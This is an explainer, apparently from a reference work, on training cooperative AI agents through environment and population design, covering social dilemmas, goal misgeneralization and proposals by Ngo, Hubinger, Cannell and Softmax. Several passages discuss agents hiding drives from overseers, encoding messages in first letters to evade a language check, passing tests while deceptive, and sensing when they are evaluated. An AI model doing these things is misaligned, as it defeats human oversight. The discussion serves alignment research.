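# Growing cooperative AI through training environments and populations instead of specified rewards

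## Background: social dilemmas and agents that learn from each other

Growing cooperative AI is an approach to building AI agents that cooperate with each other and with people. Its supporters propose to choose the social world in which agents train and let cooperation emerge there, instead of writing it into the reward. They would set the world's rules, tasks and institutions (environment design) and decide which agents train together, who meets whom and which agents to copy (population design). The usual alternative is reward specification, in which developers write down a score for good behaviour, or learn one from human feedback, and train the agent to maximise it. The subject takes its vocabulary from machine learning, game theory and the study of how cooperation evolves.

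### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step an agent, which here means a program that acts in some environment, observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that connects what it observes to how likely it is to take each action. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the standard aim, which is to make the discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

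G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training adjusts the policy, usually by changing the weights of a neural network, to increase the discounted sum of rewards. It does not check whether the behaviour that scores well is what the developer intended.

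Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* that when several agents learn in one environment, each improvement in one agent's policy changes the environment for all the others, so no agent learns in a stable environment. An agent whose partner has a fixed policy can try many policies and keep the one that earns the most reward, but a partner that also learns will respond to what the agent does. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of an online course, illustrates this with two friends who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If one of them always chooses Stravinsky, the other is never rewarded for choosing Bach, and a partner that learns from reward will end up choosing Stravinsky every time.

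Du and colleagues classify multi-agent settings by how the agents' rewards relate. Agents on a team share one reward, which removes any conflict of interest but makes it hard to tell whose action earned the reward. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Research on growing cooperation mostly concerns the mixed-motive case, where each agent has its own reward and their interests partly align and partly conflict.

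### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest mixed-motive game has two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to the player on the left and the second is the payoff to the player along the top.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

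If the partner cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore the dominant choice, meaning that it is better whatever the partner does. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

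The prisoner's dilemma is one of a class of games called social dilemmas, in which each player can gain by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) formally defines these games by four conditions. The first three are that mutual cooperation must have a higher payoff than mutual defection (here 3 against 1), being exploited (3 against 0), and taking turns exploiting each other (3 against an average of 2.5). The fourth is that players must have a reason to defect, either greed or fear. Greed is a reason when exploiting a cooperator has a higher payoff than cooperating with one (5 against 3), and fear is a reason when mutual defection has a higher payoff than being the only cooperator (1 against 0). Either is enough, and the prisoner's dilemma has both.

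Reward-seeking learners slide towards defection here because cooperating more lowers an agent's own payoff, whatever its partner does. If the agent cooperates with probability x and its partner with probability y, the agent's average payoff is 1 − x + 4y − xy, which falls at a rate of 1 + y as x increases. A learner that follows the gradient of its own payoff therefore always moves towards less cooperation. It moves faster when the partner is more cooperative, because there is then more to gain from defecting.

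Baumann ran this experiment with nearly the same payoffs (4 instead of 5 for exploiting a cooperator). Each of the two learners had one adjustable number that set its chance of cooperating, which started at 25%. After 4,000 episodes, the probability of mutual cooperation was 0.004%, averaged over ten runs, and the pair's expected joint payoff was 2.02 out of a possible 6.

### Cooperation as a course of action

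In the matrix game, cooperating is a single move. A real fishing fleet spares its stock through thousands of decisions over years, and it has to learn how to fish while it learns whether to hold back. Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to capture this. It is a game of many steps in which cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies, and it counts as a social dilemma when the long-run payoffs of the cooperative and defecting policies pass the same four-part test.

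Gathering, for example, is a grid world, a small map of squares on which two agents collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a set delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is out of the game for a set time. Hitting the other player earns no reward and only leaves the shooter alone with the apples, so the researchers counted policies that fired the beam often as defecting.

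The researchers then trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps while varying how fast the apples grew back and how long a player stayed out of the game after being hit. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer, and less so when apples were plentiful. To find out what sort of game this was, they took peaceful policies from the generous worlds and aggressive ones from the harsh worlds, matched them against each other and used the results to fill in payoff tables. Most of the tables that met the test for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas.

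The reward was one point per apple in all of these worlds, yet the agents ranged from fairly peaceful to hostile. This is early evidence that the training environment can shape social behaviour. It does not establish that self-interested learners usually defect, since in the richest worlds an agent could not pick apples fast enough to gain anything from removing its rival. The agents' abilities also affected their behaviour. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where the hard skill is aiming the beam, and less likely to defect in a second game, a wolf hunt where the hard skill is coordinating with a partner.

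### What self-interested learners usually do

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that agents usually end up defecting when each maximises its own reward. It trained agents in nine sequential social dilemmas, once with an individual reward for each agent and once with a common reward for the whole group. Individual rewards produced lower returns in all nine. In Harvest Open, where apples grow back only if the agents leave some standing, the return was 67 with individual rewards and 420 with a common reward. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, the returns were 0 and 970. An agent that cleans the river loses picking time, while the benefit is shared by everyone, so agents with individual rewards neglected the river and no apples grew. Work on incentive schemes, such as *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing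 Rewards* (2026), also starts from the observation that independent learners often end up in mutual defection unless someone changes their rewards or incentives.

Selfish learners sometimes learn to cooperate, mostly in games where the same players meet repeatedly and a partner's later response can make cooperation worthwhile. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When all of them adjusted their strategies at the same rate, the population converged on unconditional defection. When their learning rates differed enough, it settled on a forgiving kind of reciprocity with nearly the best possible collective payoff. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that two learners in a repeated game can reach high cooperation,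 low cooperation or full defection, depending on their learning settings. Defection wins out when the players ignore experience or are short-sighted. But giving more weight to future rewards doesn't always help. In the game Gathering, agents that did so defected more, because the benefit of getting rid of a rival comes only later.

### Outer and inner alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) splits it into two parts. Outer alignment concerns the gap between what the developers intend and the objective they train on. Inner alignment concerns the gap between that objective and the one the trained system pursues. The paper defines inner alignment only for systems that search internally for plans that score well on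 some goal of their own. Many later writers apply the term more loosely, to any trained agent whose behaviour serves something other than its training objective.

Clean Up can illustrate an outer failure, although Guo and colleagues do not use the term. If a developer wants a thriving orchard but rewards each agent only for the apples it picks, the objective differs from the intention, and the orchard ends up without apples.

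The standard example of an inner failure is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, which was exactly what they wanted it to do. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) examined the internal state of agents trained on the same game and found signs that they did not represent the coin at all.

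*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case closer to the social settings of cooperation research. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and during training it shared the world with an expert bot that always took the correct route. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong route, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe its reward falling further and further below zero. The choice of training partner had determined what the agent learned to do, even though the reward was correct. Shah and colleagues use "goal" to mean only that the behaviour is consistent with pursuing something, which requires no inner representation or desire.

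### Why rewards are hard to specify

The main reason to look for alternatives to specified rewards is that good rewards are hard to write. A reward has to rank behaviour in situations its author has not thought of, and an agent that trains on it for millions of steps will encounter many of them. When the agent scores well through a flaw the designers did not foresee, researchers call it specification gaming.

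The same problem affects measures of cooperation. In the Harvest games, Guo and colleagues counted the apples left standing as a sign of restraint. This is sensible as long as agents want apples, but an agent that picks nothing also does very well on this measure. When the researchers trained agents with a reward term that favoured the welfare of others, some held back so much that the group's harvest fell.

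Rewarding every agent for the group's total creates its own problem, because an agent can collect the common reward while others do the work. Guo and colleagues tested blends of individual and common reward, varying how much a co-player's reward counted for an agent relative to its own. In Clean Up, the best return was 1,780, when a co-player's reward counted half as much, compared with 970 under a fully common reward, though results varied considerably between runs. In Gift Refinement, a game about trusting others with tokens, the group did much worse with anything short of a fully common reward, which returned 505, compared with 342 for the nearest blend tested. The best weight differed between games, and the researchers found it by trying several.

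It is also not always clear what the reward should favour. Suppose two agents can reach one deal that gives them gains of 10 and 1, or another that gives them 4 each. The first has the larger sum (11 against 8) and the second the larger product (16 against 10), and Baumann describes serious theories of bargaining and welfare that support each criterion. Someone would also have to set the rewards of every agent involved. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that most people and companies would rather have an assistant that protects their interests than one that always puts the common good first, so agents from different owners are unlikely to share a reward.

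Extra rewards can produce cooperation while they last. Baumann added a planning agent that handed out extra rewards and punishments, and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose to 98.7%. He then switched the planner off, and after another 4,000 episodes mutual cooperation had fallen to 0.48%. Without the planner, defecting again earned each learner a higher reward, and the learners went back to it. Cooperation survived the switch in Stag Hunt, where cooperating is already the best response to a cooperator.

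Even with a correct reward, an agent can learn the wrong goal, as happened in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced that failure without changing the reward, by placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues fixed a similar failure, in which an agent kept collecting shields after all the monsters were dead, by using longer training episodes that included stretches without monsters. In both cases the experimenters changed the training environment, but they already knew which misleading correlation they had to break.

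## The proposals and the argument behind them

Repairs like these are harder in the environments where the AI researcher Richard Ngo expects developers to train the most capable agents, because nobody can say which behaviour is right in them. In a series of blog posts from 2020, he asked how to influence such agents' goals and looked for much of the answer in the design of the training environment. Evan Hubinger, Jacob Cannell and the company Softmax have since made related proposals.

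### Ngo: goals that come from interaction

Ngo (2020) argues in *Multi-agent safety* that it could be extremely difficult to write a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that builds general skills, rich enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a person). In board games such as Go, developers avoid this problem through self-play, where the agent plays against itself and so always has an opponent of about its own strength. A large simulated world with many learners extends the idea, because every agent that improves creates a new problem for the others. Ngo considers this a plausible route to AGI, since human evolution is a precedent for it.

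Ngo predicts that if AGI does come about this way, the reward will not directly encourage the agents' most intelligent behaviour. For example, a developer might reward a group of agents for gathering virtual food. To get more of it than their rivals, the agents may work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. The developer cares much more about these skills than about the food, but the skills are hard to recognise and reward. Ngo therefore expects researchers to choose a crude reward and rely on competition and cooperation among the agents to produce the skills.

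This undermines the usual ways of supervising training, which assume a task that people want done, so that somebody can judge the result. There is no right way to forage for virtual food, but the motives that agents pick up while foraging may last. Ngo compares their training to evolution, which took a very long time to give humans abstract thought, memory and basic drives. A person then needs only a few years of learning to prepare for a modern job. Similarly, he expects developers to train agents for a long time in simulation and then briefly on useful work. He doubts that the brief phase would remove a drive, such as amassing resources, that had helped agents throughout the simulation, since an AI working as a chief executive might hide the drive instead of losing it.

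Ngo's first remedy is to train obedience during the long phase. Humans or their avatars would give instructions inside the simulated world, with large rewards for following them and large penalties for disobeying. Many instructions should go against what the agents already want, and some might even ask for things that nobody would want in reality, so that only following instructions reliably earns reward. The commands should also come plainly and directly from people. He argues that evolution never got humans to pursue the spread of their genes as a goal, because the concept was too abstract for their motivational systems to pick up.

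One reader of the post pointed out that in a population that obeys a voice from the sky, any agent can climb a tree and shout for food. Selection would then favour agents that distrust every instruction outside the exact format they are used to, which would prepare them poorly for following instructions in the real world. Another reader argued that agents that already want to survive and gather resources would learn to obey as a means to those ends. Ngo agreed that this was a concern, but he hoped that instructions could begin perhaps 20% of the way through training instead of 99%, and that trainers could choose instructions that oppose whatever motives the agents had by then.

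### Ngo's planner and worker

Later in 2020 Ngo considered the structure of the training environment. His example was the evolution of altruism, which can spread when cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. He suggested that different conditions might have made humans kinder. If people could see into each other's brains, cooperation would be easier and more advantageous, and if our ancestors had often cooperated with many other species, we would probably feel more broadly altruistic today. He offers these examples to build intuition and does not think such interventions are robust enough to make AI safe.

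He also concedes that it would probably be much easier to get cooperation by changing the rewards directly so that each agent gains when others do. He looks for another method because agents with such rewards might still learn to want resources, which are useful for helping others as well as oneself. Unless the training world is purely cooperative, it will also keep rewarding them for beating competitors. So he asks how to train agents that care only about fulfilling others' goals and have no goals of their own.

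The setup he favours has two agents with different roles. The planner receives detailed instructions in ordinary language for a task that is too complicated for it to do alone. The worker earns the same reward as the planner but never sees the instructions. It gets only short commands and feedback from the planner, so it has to work out what the planner wants. Training then varies the conditions in three ways:

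- The pair works on a very wide range of tasks, so that the worker learns the general skill of inferring what someone wants and acting on it.
- The planner's instructions and reward change even within an episode, so a worker that stops listening loses reward.
- Each worker serves many different planners, so it does not adapt to the habits of a single one.

Suppose the worker learns to stockpile wood because wood was useful in most of its early tasks. In a task that needs speed and no wood, it will do worse than a worker that simply follows commands. Ngo wants the tasks to vary enough that, for any unwanted goal the worker might learn, pursuing it does worse than obeying in at least one task. Moving the coin in CoinRun did this for one known correlation, but Ngo wants it for correlations that nobody has identified, so the whole proposal depends on the process that generates the tasks. If it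 works, the planner and worker together may form a highly capable agent, and he hopes each will be safe when used separately.

The worker would learn something narrower than cooperation in a social dilemma, because it shares one reward with the planner and so never practises dealing with someone whose interests conflict with its own. The basic setup also has nothing to keep the commands in a human language. One reader suggested penalising the planner for messages that a language model would not recognise as English, but added that good English can still carry a code, for example in the first letters of its words.

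Ngo's other proposals are more general and, he says, more speculative. One is to have agents specialise as planners or workers. A worker that is cleverer than the planner and sees everything the planner sees will sometimes get more reward by overriding a command, whereas a worker that cannot see most of the world does better to obey. Another is to make agents depend on learning from others. Agents that can discover little by themselves have more reason to listen, and a permanent record that all of them can easily read and write would help them pass on knowledge. The last is to give agents tasks that need many of them to act together. An agent achieves little alone on such tasks, and the others may learn to detect and punish disobedience because it harms them too.

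In *Shaping safer goals*, his introduction to the series, Ngo describes all the techniques as "speculative brainstorming" and is not confident in any of them. One key concern is that the concepts agents learn in simulation will not carry over to the real world. Agents might learn to obey a broad class of artificial agents but not want to obey humans, who are very different. He would include some training with real people, though he expects this to be too expensive for more than a small share of the total. He would then test agents in new worlds with AIs they had never met, ideally ones trained in very different ways.

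### Hubinger: an environment plus an inspection

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, turned the idea into a two-step procedure. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) lists the procedure first, but only for ease of teaching, and compares it with ten other proposals without recommending it over them.

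In step one, developers use reinforcement learning to train an agent in an environment that encourages cooperation, honesty and corrigibility (tolerating or even assisting human corrections and safeguards). The aim is to mimic the evolutionary forces that made humans generally cooperative. Hubinger cites OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, in which teams of simulated agents hide from and search for each other, as an example of existing work. Developers could also reward the agent for following human instructions, as Ngo had suggested.

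In step two, people inspect the resulting agent. They use transparency tools, which aim to reveal what a model is computing internally, and adversarial training, which involves searching for situations that make it misbehave. If they find something dangerous, they can discard the model and start again. Ngo's tests mainly measure how agents behave in new worlds, and an agent with bad motives might behave well just to pass. Inspecting its internals could expose those motives, although Hubinger thinks tools applied after training are unlikely to catch a model that is actively trying to deceive.

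### Cannell: raising altruists in simulated societies

Jacob Cannell wants to copy evolution's methods more literally. Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, argues that deep learning is converging on the design of the brain, and that developers can therefore borrow and improve the mechanisms that make people care about each other. His agents would develop in four stages:

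1. The agent starts out selfish. Its motive is empowerment, the drive to increase its influence over the future, which gets it to learn without detailed rewards.
2. It grows up among other agents and learns to predict them, which includes learning what they want.
3. A built-in mechanism connects these predictions to the agent's own utility function, the part that ranks outcomes.
4. By the end of its development, concern for others has taken over from the selfish drive.

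Mathematically, empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and what it later observes, which is roughly how much its choices affect its future. An agent whose four possible actions reliably lead to four different places can have two bits of empowerment, while an agent that ends up in the same place whatever it does has none. Cannell thinks AGI probably needs a drive for empowerment and considers it "obviously dangerous" when nothing tempers it.

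At the third stage the agent's goal would become, in simplified form, a weighted average of what it predicts that others want:

U = w₁Û₁ + w₂Û₂ + …

Here Û₁ is the agent's estimate of the first other agent's utility and w₁ is the weight it gives to that agent. Cannell thinks the agent will learn these estimates anyway, because it must model the goals of the intelligent agents around it in order to predict them. The estimates are hard to find, since the relevant circuit may form anywhere in the network and at any point in its development. He theorizes that evolution solved this with simple inborn circuits that respond to roughly the same things as the later, learned ones, and that the brain connects the two when they fire together. Imprinting, in which a young animal bonds with whatever it meets early on, shows how the method fails if the early environment is wrong. For AI, Cannell would train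 some early agents, use debugging tools to find the circuit that represents what others want, and build a simplified copy into later agents to serve as the inborn circuit.

Cannell therefore leaves less to the environment than Ngo does. A social upbringing teaches the agent what others want, but designers have to build in its concern for them.

The environment is also used for testing. A simbox, short for simulation sandbox, is a closed virtual world in which developers observe how agents of a given design treat others. The simplest could be a text adventure run by a language model, and the most advanced a detailed fantasy world with magic in place of technology. Human judges score the agents' altruism and can inspect their thoughts, but the agents never learn of the scores, so they can't adapt to what the judges like. In the most ambitious version, one agent wins enough power to decide the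 fate of its world. It can resurrect and permanently empower all the others at the cost of its own life, or take permanent power at their expense. The developers could also copy the losers out of several finished worlds and ask them which winner's world they would prefer to live in.

This works only if the agents do not suspect they are being tested. Cannell would keep them in worlds without advanced technology, where they would have no concept of a computer. He worries more about religion, because a selfish agent that expects judgement after death has a reason to behave well. He therefore wants world designers to write belief systems without such judgement. These conditions rule out agents trained on much of the internet, as today's leading models are.

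Bayesian Investor's *Blog post review* (2022) finds promise in the simboxes but expects the approach to fail by default, either because computing costs make it uncompetitive or because developers release agents after too little testing. The reviewer argues that a small village might be enough to expose many types of psychopathy, but that testing how an agent treats outsiders needs a larger society. Finding the right instincts could take very many trial runs, since evolution may have taken half a billion years to produce them. Cannell estimates that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once, but only if they share most of their memories and skills. Bayesian Investor notes that this sharing makes it hard to test a diverse set of instincts.

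### Softmax: alignment as membership of a group

The company Softmax pursues the approach with its own software. Its founders are Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, according to *Alignment first intelligence later* (2025), which was written by a friend of the company who received research funding from it. Shear also founded the streaming site Twitch and served as interim chief executive of OpenAI. In the interview *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*, published by the investment firm a16z, he rejects aligning AI through control and steering, and argues for systems that care about people and can refuse harmful requests.

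Softmax's *Align to flourish* contrasts two kinds of alignment. In hierarchical alignment, a person or a set of rules controls the AI. Softmax argues that this works until the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter, so it is least reliable when people need it most. In organic alignment, individuals that depend on each other come to share the goal of the group's flourishing. The main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different work but serve the same organism.

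Softmax wants to recreate this in steps. Agents in simple game-like worlds first learn to align in small groups. If that succeeds, each group will act as a larger agent, and the interactions among these larger agents will become the training environment for the next level. The company hopes that after enough rounds, the agents will be able to align with humans.

Biologists usually explain the cooperation of cells by their descent from a single fertilised egg, which gives them nearly identical genes and so little to gain from competing. AI agents and humans have no such common interest to begin with, which weakens the analogy with the body. Softmax claims that smarter agents are better at aligning themselves, but greater intelligence would also make an agent better at exploiting the group. Shear accepts that organic alignment can fail, and has compared its failures to cancer and those of hierarchical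 alignment to coups.

The company calls its training idea Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution. Agarwal (2026) introduces it in *Red Button, Blue Button* through an online poll in which everyone must press one of two buttons. Those who press red always survive, while those who press blue survive only if most people press blue. Language models that answered quickly often chose blue, and models that reasoned at length more often chose red, because red is never worse for the individual. Agarwal cautions that the results are inconclusive because small changes in wording alter the answers.

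Agarwal argues that models pick up cooperative habits from human text, and that training on mathematics and code then teaches them to find the best individual move while treating everyone else's choices as fixed. Neither prepares them to take into account who else is choosing and how, which is what matters most in the poll. If most people will press blue, another blue vote makes everyone a little safer, but if most will press red, it adds a death. The death toll is highest when blue falls just short of half.

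Agarwal proposes to train agents in environments where bargaining, reputation, public goods and broken trust have real consequences, and to reward them for reasoning well about each other and staying in cooperative arrangements that survive selfish incentives. Language models learned some programming from reading code and improved greatly by training on tasks with checkable answers, so social reasoning might improve the same way. But Agarwal names no test for whether an agent has sustained cooperation well that is comparable to the pass-or-fail tests used for programs, and does not explain how to compute the reward. Agarwal also admits that life among many agents has produced cancers, slavery and factory farming, and that AI agents in an arms race might become better at defecting and hiding their motives.

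Two essays by Bloomin and Shear followed in October 2026. According to *Writing*, Softmax's index of its essays, *Origins of Trust* contrasts two theories of where trust in AI systems comes from. *The Field of AI Alignment* reviews the main approaches to alignment, including their assumptions, funding and weakest points.

The software is easier to examine. *MettaGrid Environment* describes an open-source grid world in which agents manage energy, gather resources, fight and share. The related research project Metta AI studies how kinship and mate selection affect cooperation, which at least addresses the agents' lack of a common interest. On top of MettaGrid, Softmax built the Alignment League Benchmark, a contest meant to measure how well agents cooperate with other AIs and with people. *CoGames*, the software package for entering it, launched with a single game, Cogs vs Clips. Players can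 communicate only through emoji-like signals and movement. Because Softmax gives each team a collective score to make cooperation essential, the game tests coordination and is not a social dilemma.

By September 2026 the company described itself as a universe of multiplayer games for people and their coding agents, with live leagues and rankings. Some of the newer games put players' interests in conflict. In one game listed in Softmax's *Division standings*, language-model agents negotiate, make transfers and elect a consul who taxes everyone and divides the proceeds. The richest player at the end wins, so an agent can do well by forming an alliance and then betraying it. Softmax's *Media* lists a July 2025 technical talk on using multi-agent training to evolve cooperation, but the company's lists of essays and talks include no paper that reports whether agents from its worlds acquired a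 lasting tendency to cooperate.

### The argument in five premises

Ngo wants an obedient worker, Cannell an altruist and Softmax a loyal member of a group. Their proposals nevertheless rely on much the same argument:

1. Developers can build settings in which cooperating pays.
2. Agents that train in these settings learn to cooperate.
3. They acquire a lasting disposition to cooperate, and not only a strategy that suits the training setting.
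4. The disposition extends to humans and to situations outside training.
5. It survives later training and growth in the agents' power.

If all five premises hold, developers can produce agents that cooperate with people without writing down in a reward everything that cooperation requires. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones held, would put the chance that all five hold at only about 33%. Testing helps only if it reveals a failure, because developers can then try again.

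Premises 1 and 2 can be true while premise 3 is false. Baumann's learners, for instance, went back to defecting once the extra rewards stopped. To avoid this, Cannell proposes building the transition to altruism into the agent, so that it does not depend on continued rewards. Ngo proposes varying the tasks until obedience is the only goal that works well in all of them.

Agarwal hints at a way to weaken premise 3. If reputation, audits and institutions constrain agents after release, cooperation may still benefit them, and a conditional strategy could be enough. But such constraints work only on agents that need or fear others, so relying on them makes premise 5 harder to defend. Cannell's final test is designed for agents that do neither, since the winning agent no longer gains anything by being kind.

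On premise 4, most of the proposals bring in humans only late. Softmax's programme makes alignment with people its last step, and Ngo expects real humans to take part in only a small share of training. Cannell's agents would meet few humans, if any, before their designers trusted them, so the artificial characters in the simbox would have to resemble people closely enough for the agents' kindness to carry over to humans.

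Ngo's argument about brief fine-tuning supports one half of premise 5. If brief later training cannot remove a drive to hoard resources, it should not easily remove a drive to cooperate either. The argument does not support the half about power, because an agent that cooperated only while it needed partners could stop without unlearning anything.

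## Where designing the environment ends and specifying the reward begins

Developers can make cooperation advantageous for agents by changing their environment or by changing the rewards they receive for what happens in it. The two can be hard to tell apart, and some methods called environment design work mainly by changing the reward.

### Definitions and levers

When several agents train together, each agent i has a reward function rᵢ(x, a) that maps the state x and the actions a of all the agents to a number. The agent adjusts its policy to increase the discounted sum of these numbers, averaged over chance events and the co-players it meets.

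Reward specification means choosing each agent's reward function rᵢ. Environment design and population design both leave rᵢ unchanged. Environment design sets how actions change the state, what each agent can observe, which actions it can take and how long an episode lasts. Population design sets who the co-players are and which agents the developers keep or copy afterwards.

Research on automatically generated training worlds mostly treats the reward function as separate from the settings that vary between worlds. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) defines a world with open settings that affect how actions change the state, and defines the reward function separately. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) extends this definition to worlds with several agents. In the maze example of *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment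 Design* (2024), the settings determine where the goal and obstacles are, while the reward function is the same in every maze. But in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), the open settings can also control the reward function, so readers cannot tell from the name "unsupervised environment design" whether a method keeps the reward function fixed.

For cooperation, designers have six main levers:

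| Lever | What the designer sets | Kind of design |
|---|---|---|
| Length of interaction | How often the same agents meet, and whether they know when it will end | Environment |
| Information | What agents can see of each other's actions, gains and history | Environment |
| Institutions | Tools and rules for fines, payments, contracts or common stores | Environment |
| Matching | Who meets whom | Population |
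| Composition | How many agents there are, and of what kinds | Population |
| Selection | Which agents to keep, copy or discard | Population |

The length of interaction matters because a known ending can undo cooperation. If two players know that round 100 of a prisoner's dilemma is the last, both should defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can then change round 100, so they should defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) notes that because of this argument, called backward induction, cooperation in a social dilemma can often be an equilibrium only when the game has no fixed end.

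Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) show the effect of composition in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They trained agents in Commons Harvest, an orchard game like Harvest Open, starting with one agent and adding others one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the orchard alive in all five training runs, but with five to seven agents the harvest collapsed, even though each apple was still worth 1 point. An agent that overharvests bears much of the later loss itself in a small group, but in a larger group most of the loss falls on others.

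### Changing the reward instead

The alternative is to make each agent care about its partner's payoff. Suppose that each player in the prisoner's dilemma receives a share s of its partner's payoff and keeps 1 − s of its own. With the standard payoffs, its choices are then worth:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperating is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner cooperates** | 3(1 − s) + 3s = 3 | 5(1 − s) + 0s = 5 − 5s | s > 0.4 |
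| **Partner defects** | 0(1 − s) + 5s = 5s | 1(1 − s) + 1s = 1 | s > 0.2 |

Once s exceeds 0.4, cooperation is the dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the partner does, even in a single round between strangers. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the stable outcome has one player cooperating and the other exploiting it. At s = 0.3, for example, a player gets 3.5 for exploiting a cooperator and 3 for cooperating with one, but 1.5 for cooperating with a defector and only 1 for defecting against one.

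Willis and colleagues worked out the general theory in terms of how much of their own reward players can keep while still resolving the dilemma. In a version where exploiting a cooperator earns 4, players can keep up to three quarters. In a three-player version where each cooperator helps both of the others, they can keep only three fifths. If each cooperator helps only one player, they can again keep three quarters, provided that each gives the remaining quarter to the player whose help it needs. How much players must share therefore depends on who affects whom as well as on the size of the group.

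In later experiments, Willis and colleagues measured the threshold in games of many steps by training seven selfish agents, then raising the amount of sharing in stages until the group did as well as it could. Each agent could keep between 29% and 33% of its reward in Commons Harvest, and between 25% and 29% in Clean Up. At 25%, an agent's own apple counts twice as much as a co-player's. Guo and colleagues found their best return in Clean Up at the same ratio. The thresholds are estimates from five runs, and they apply to agents that have already learned to be selfish. Agents that had only played alone learned to cooperate with somewhat less sharing.

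When a game has no fixed end, cooperation can become an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too. By contrast, if agents share enough of their rewards, cooperation becomes the best choice whatever their partners do.

### Cases near the boundary

One way to classify a method is to ask whether it would give an agent a different score for exactly the same events, down to who eats each apple. If it would, it changes the reward. Reward sharing clearly does, as do related methods that randomize agents' regard for one another, evolve a neural network to supply extra rewards, or vary how much agents weigh others' payoffs (their social value orientation). Other methods change both the environment and the reward.

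**Inequity aversion.** Some people dislike unequal outcomes, even when they come out ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave learning agents this preference. With two players, the utility is:

U = own payoff − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which the agent is ahead)

With two players, only one penalty can apply at a time. In larger groups, each penalty is averaged over the other players. The researchers loosely call the first penalty envy and the second guilt. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β, so cooperating is better once β exceeds 0.4, the same threshold as for sharing. But against a defector, cooperating is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium however strong the preferences are.

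In games of many steps, the players' rewards arrive at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards fade. They trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, versions of the river and orchard games. In both, agents could fire a fining beam that took 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. Ordinary selfish agents failed to reach good outcomes even with the beam. In Cleanup, five agents with guilt did much better, and two of them consistently cleaned the river. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, a single envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined those who overharvested, but the group lost huge amounts to fines.

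The envious agent has a different reward function, so for that agent this is reward specification. The other four still score 1 point per apple and lose 50 when they are hit. Only a partner has changed for them, so in their case the same intervention is population design. The researchers acknowledge that the mix of agents is an additional setting that someone has to choose. Agents with guilt also need many others like them, because selfish agents can exploit them.

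The beam is hard to classify as part of the environment or part of the reward. In Gathering, a player hit by the beam lost time but no points, so the deterrent came entirely from the environment. A fine of 50 points also punishes the target, but it has to be written into the reward function.

**Agents that pay each other.** Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, reject the assumption that a reward function cannot change during training. Each of their agents has an ordinary policy and a second neural network that sends rewards to the other agents. Learning takes place in four steps:

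1. The agents play an episode, and the second networks hand out rewards.
2. Each agent updates its policy to increase its game rewards plus the rewards it received.
3. The agents play again with the updated policies.
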